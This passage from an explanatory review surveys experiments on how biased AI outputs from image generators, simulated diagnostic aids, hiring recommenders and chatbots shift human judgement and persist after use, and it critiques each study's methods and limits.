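A bigger weakness is that the control group saw fractals. This comparison shows that repeating the task does not by itself make people choose more White men, but it doesn't show that the change depended on AI, because 100 photographs from a magazine, 85 of them of White men, might have had the same effect. Participants who had just seen hundreds of pictures of financial managers may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

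The experiment does not establish that Stable Diffusion amplified the bias in its training data either, since Glickman and Sharot compared its images with the workforce. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compares images from an earlier version of the system with its training data. The images at first appeared about 13% more biased than the training pictures for the same occupations. But the training captions often include details that researchers' short prompts leave out, such as words that indicate gender, and this mismatch may exaggerate the amplification.

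Glickman and Sharot's 85% figure comes from one prompt given to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is now old, but newer versions are not reliably fairer. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, including 2.1. Gender bias grew from version 1.5 to the later SDXL, then partly receded in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. On average, the share of women in the models' images was 20 to 46 percentage points lower than in American job statistics.

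No one knows how long any of these effects last. In the experiments with faces and dots, the researchers measured people's bias while they were still working with the AI, and in the experiment with pictures they measured it once, after people had seen the images. Glickman and Sharot leave this question to future research. A study published in *Scientific Reports* in October 2023, with the psychologist Helena Matute as senior researcher, found that a bias people had picked up from an AI could continue after they stopped using it, according to Scientific American.

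## Why people may learn quickly from AI, and what other studies find

In the experiment with faces, people picked up a network's bias but barely changed when they saw other people's answers. Glickman and Sharot (2024) offer a general explanation in *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans*. They argue that people learn from AI much as they learn from each other, but perhaps faster and more efficiently. They call this hyper-learning and give three reasons for it: AI provides a clearer signal, its capacity to process data lets it produce persuasive arguments, and in some fields people think it knows more than humans do.

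### A clear signal, good arguments and a reputation for knowledge

An adviser's bias is easier to detect when the adviser makes smaller random errors. Suppose two advisers both give estimates that are 5 points too high on average, but the first also makes random errors of about 20 points and the second makes random errors of only 5. Someone who compared the estimates with the truth would need about 64 of them from the first adviser to detect the bias (by two standard errors), but only 4 from the second. The number of estimates needed grows with the square of the size of the random errors.

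Glickman and Sharot note that AI judgements tend to be less noisy than people's. This may be why people learn from AI quickly, but the evidence is indirect because the network in the face experiment also had a larger bias for people to learn. A direct test would compare advisers with the same bias but different amounts of noise. Low noise is also not unique to AI, since a very consistent person would have the same advantage.

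The experiments with faces and dots can't test the claim about arguments, because the algorithms gave answers without reasons. Chatbots can explain their answers, and in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025, they were more persuasive than people in online debates, especially when they could tailor their arguments to the opponent, according to Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*. But persuading someone of one point is different from teaching them to judge the next case. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a chatbot was good at correcting people's false beliefs, but over the four weeks of the study, people became less accurate at judging new items without its help.

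The evidence about reputation is more direct. People in the face experiment changed their answers more than twice as often when they thought the advice came from an AI. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis and could then revise their answers. Some wrote that they had deferred to the AI because it seemed a reliable or expert source. Deferring was reasonable on average, since accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

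Glickman's public comments on AI have stayed close to his experiments. In The Debrief's *Researchers Reveal Startling Psychology Behind How AI Biases Affect Humans*, he warned that "biased AI systems can alter people's own beliefs", in areas from social judgement to basic perception. If people's own beliefs have changed, the change should persist after they stop using the AI. Glickman also said that accurate AI can improve people's judgement, so it is vital to make AI systems as accurate and unbiased as possible.

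### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this before Glickman and Sharot's experiments came out. Participants looked at pictures of invented tissue samples, each made of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light ones meant disease, and for the other half, more light cells did. A simulated AI labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly but mislabelled all ten samples with 40% dark cells.

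In the first experiment, 169 psychology students did the task. Those with the AI got 2.2 of the ten critical samples wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for those working alone. This difference shows only that people follow bad advice. The second and third experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, also tested people with the AI switched off.

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the task with 86 medical students. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, used it again to test whether warnings help. The table gives the share of errors on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

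| Experiment | With the AI | After losing the AI | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2025, medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |

At least half of the error rate remained each time. The bias also carried over to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. The medical students who had used the AI put 76% of these in the category that its mistakes had favoured, compared with 39% for the control group.

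Noticing the mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the third experiment of 2023, 81% of participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's advice. Practising alone first did not protect people either. The group that started without the AI got 7% of the critical samples wrong before it was turned on and 37% afterwards.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that the AI's error is equivalent to a shifted cut-off. People who learned from the AI may have started to treat a sample as mostly dark when about 35% of its cells were dark, instead of 50%. This would explain both their errors on the 40% samples and their tendency to call the evenly split ones mostly dark.

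Once they no longer had the AI, the medical students made almost no errors on the other types of sample, while the control group got 2% wrong. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a small, lasting benefit of the AI's correct advice. But a lower cut-off would also make students less likely to misjudge a sample that is 60% dark, so the bias itself could have produced the benefit.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* also criticises the statistics, which treat several answers from one student as if they came from different people. The gap between 26% and 1% is too large for this to matter much. The small benefit is less certain, because 2% is only about a dozen mistakes, and a few careless students could have made them all.

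These experiments measure a change in people's own judgement that lasts for a few minutes after the AI is removed. Vicente and Matute write of influence "in the long term", but the part without AI came straight after the part with it, and the whole 2026 version took about 13 minutes. The same two psychologists worked on all three papers, and none of the experiments compared the AI with a human adviser. The experiments therefore support the claim that people absorb an AI's bias, but they don't test whether people learn faster from AI than from each other.

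### Warnings as a test of reputation

If people learn from AI because they think it knows more than they do, a less favorable description of the AI should make them learn less. In the first of their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest nothing. With the AI on, the three groups got 13%, 20% and 29% of the critical samples wrong, in that order. With it off, they got 7%, 13% and 19% wrong. Both sets of results follow the expected order, but the differences with the AI off were not statistically significant.

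In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors across the whole task. In the third experiment, with 243 people, the same warning hardly helped while the AI was on (32% errors with the warning, 35% without). With the AI off, the warned group got 15% wrong and the unwarned group 24%, compared with 6% for people who never had the AI.

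Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people without AI. But it didn't differ significantly from the unwarned group either. A warning probably helps a little, and people seem to pick up some of the bias even when they know the AI can be wrong.

### Image generators and stereotypes

The result least favourable to Glickman and Sharot comes from *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025), which reports three studies with 1,881 people in total. Participants believed they were evaluating a new image generator. They chose prompts from a list and saw four pictures for each, all made by Stable Diffusion XL. For most participants, the list included 12 occupations, and the researchers controlled whether all, three, two or none of the four pictures matched the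 gender stereotype for the job. A baseline group saw only pictures of things like books and DVDs.

Participants then took an implicit association test, in which they sorted words as fast as they could by pressing one of two keys. People who link brilliance with men should be faster when words for men share a key with words like "genius". The test includes no advice that participants could simply follow, so it measures a change in the participants themselves, though only immediately after they have seen the pictures.

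Stereotypical pictures did not increase this bias. Pictures that went against the stereotype reduced it in the first two studies, while evenly balanced ones made no difference. So AI images can shift people's associations, but the shift here reduced bias, unlike the one in the experiment with financial managers.

The two results are compatible. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw 300 pictures of a single occupation and then chose who was likely to work in it. Sim and colleagues' participants saw 48 pictures spread over 12 occupations, then took a test about brilliance, which is only indirectly related to who does which job. Sim and colleagues suggest that a short exposure may not be enough to increase a bias that is already strong. They also found more sexist attitudes among people who used image generators more often, but this is a correlation, and the attitudes may have come first.

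Stereotypical pictures can probably affect people even without AI. Sim and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who saw stereotypical Google image results then favoured men more in hiring decisions.

### Advice about job applicants

A study from the University of Washington found much larger effects, but of a different kind. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose three of five men to interview for a job. Two of the men were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with equally good CVs. The fifth was unqualified. Anyone who left him out had to pick two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers counted how often people chose both White men.

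For high-status jobs, people chose White men 49% of the time without AI. This rose to 90% when a simulated AI recommended only White men, and fell to 9% when it recommended only other candidates. When the AI had a moderate bias, which the researchers based on real language models, people's choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor still moved towards them in some conditions.

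Participants were agreeing with advice they could see on the screen. They chose without AI only in the first round, before seeing any recommendations, so the study can't show whether their own preferences changed afterwards. The candidates were also equally good, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one, and someone with no preference could sensibly have used it to break the tie. People might resist more if the AI passed over a clearly better candidate.

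The University of Washington's news story on the study reports that bias dropped by 13% when people took an implicit association test first. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because although the order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, none of the follow-up comparisons between individual conditions was significant.

### Biased chatbots

Language models can also shift opinions. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports that Fisher and colleagues (2025) found that politically biased models moved people's views, and their decisions about how to share out resources, towards the model's position. The findings on writing with AI are more mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* also describes a study in which stereotypes persisted in stories people wrote with a model, even when it suggested words that contradicted the stereotypes, so some of the bias in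 such texts comes from the human writers.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to explain with a simple feedback loop. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that language models and human forecasters make on different kinds of question. On questions from before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns of error were very similar (a correlation of 0.87), which suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. If forecasters had then picked up the models' biases, the patterns should have stayed similar, but on questions from after the release the correlation fell to −0.28. This gives no sign that the models influenced forecasters, though it doesn't rule it out, because the mix of questions may have changed over the same period.

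### What people keep from accurate AI

Glickman's second public claim, that accurate AI can improve people's judgement, has good support while people are still working with the AI, but it is less clear how much of the improvement they keep afterwards. The most encouraging evidence comes from the board game Go. Vicente and colleagues describe research by Shin and colleagues (2023), who found that players' own moves became more accurate and more creative after the arrival of AlphaGo, a superhuman Go program. This fits the hyper-learning review's claim that people find new ways to solve problems after contact with AI, although comparing the periods before and after AlphaGo can't rule out other causes.

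*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found the opposite in randomised experiments with 1,222 people, who did arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those given AI did better while they had it, but when they lost access after 10 to 15 minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Go players may learn more because they have to make their own moves in the next game, which gives them a reason to study the AI's moves, whereas someone doing sums can just copy the answers. If so, making AI more accurate would improve the answers people get from it without necessarily improving their own judgement.
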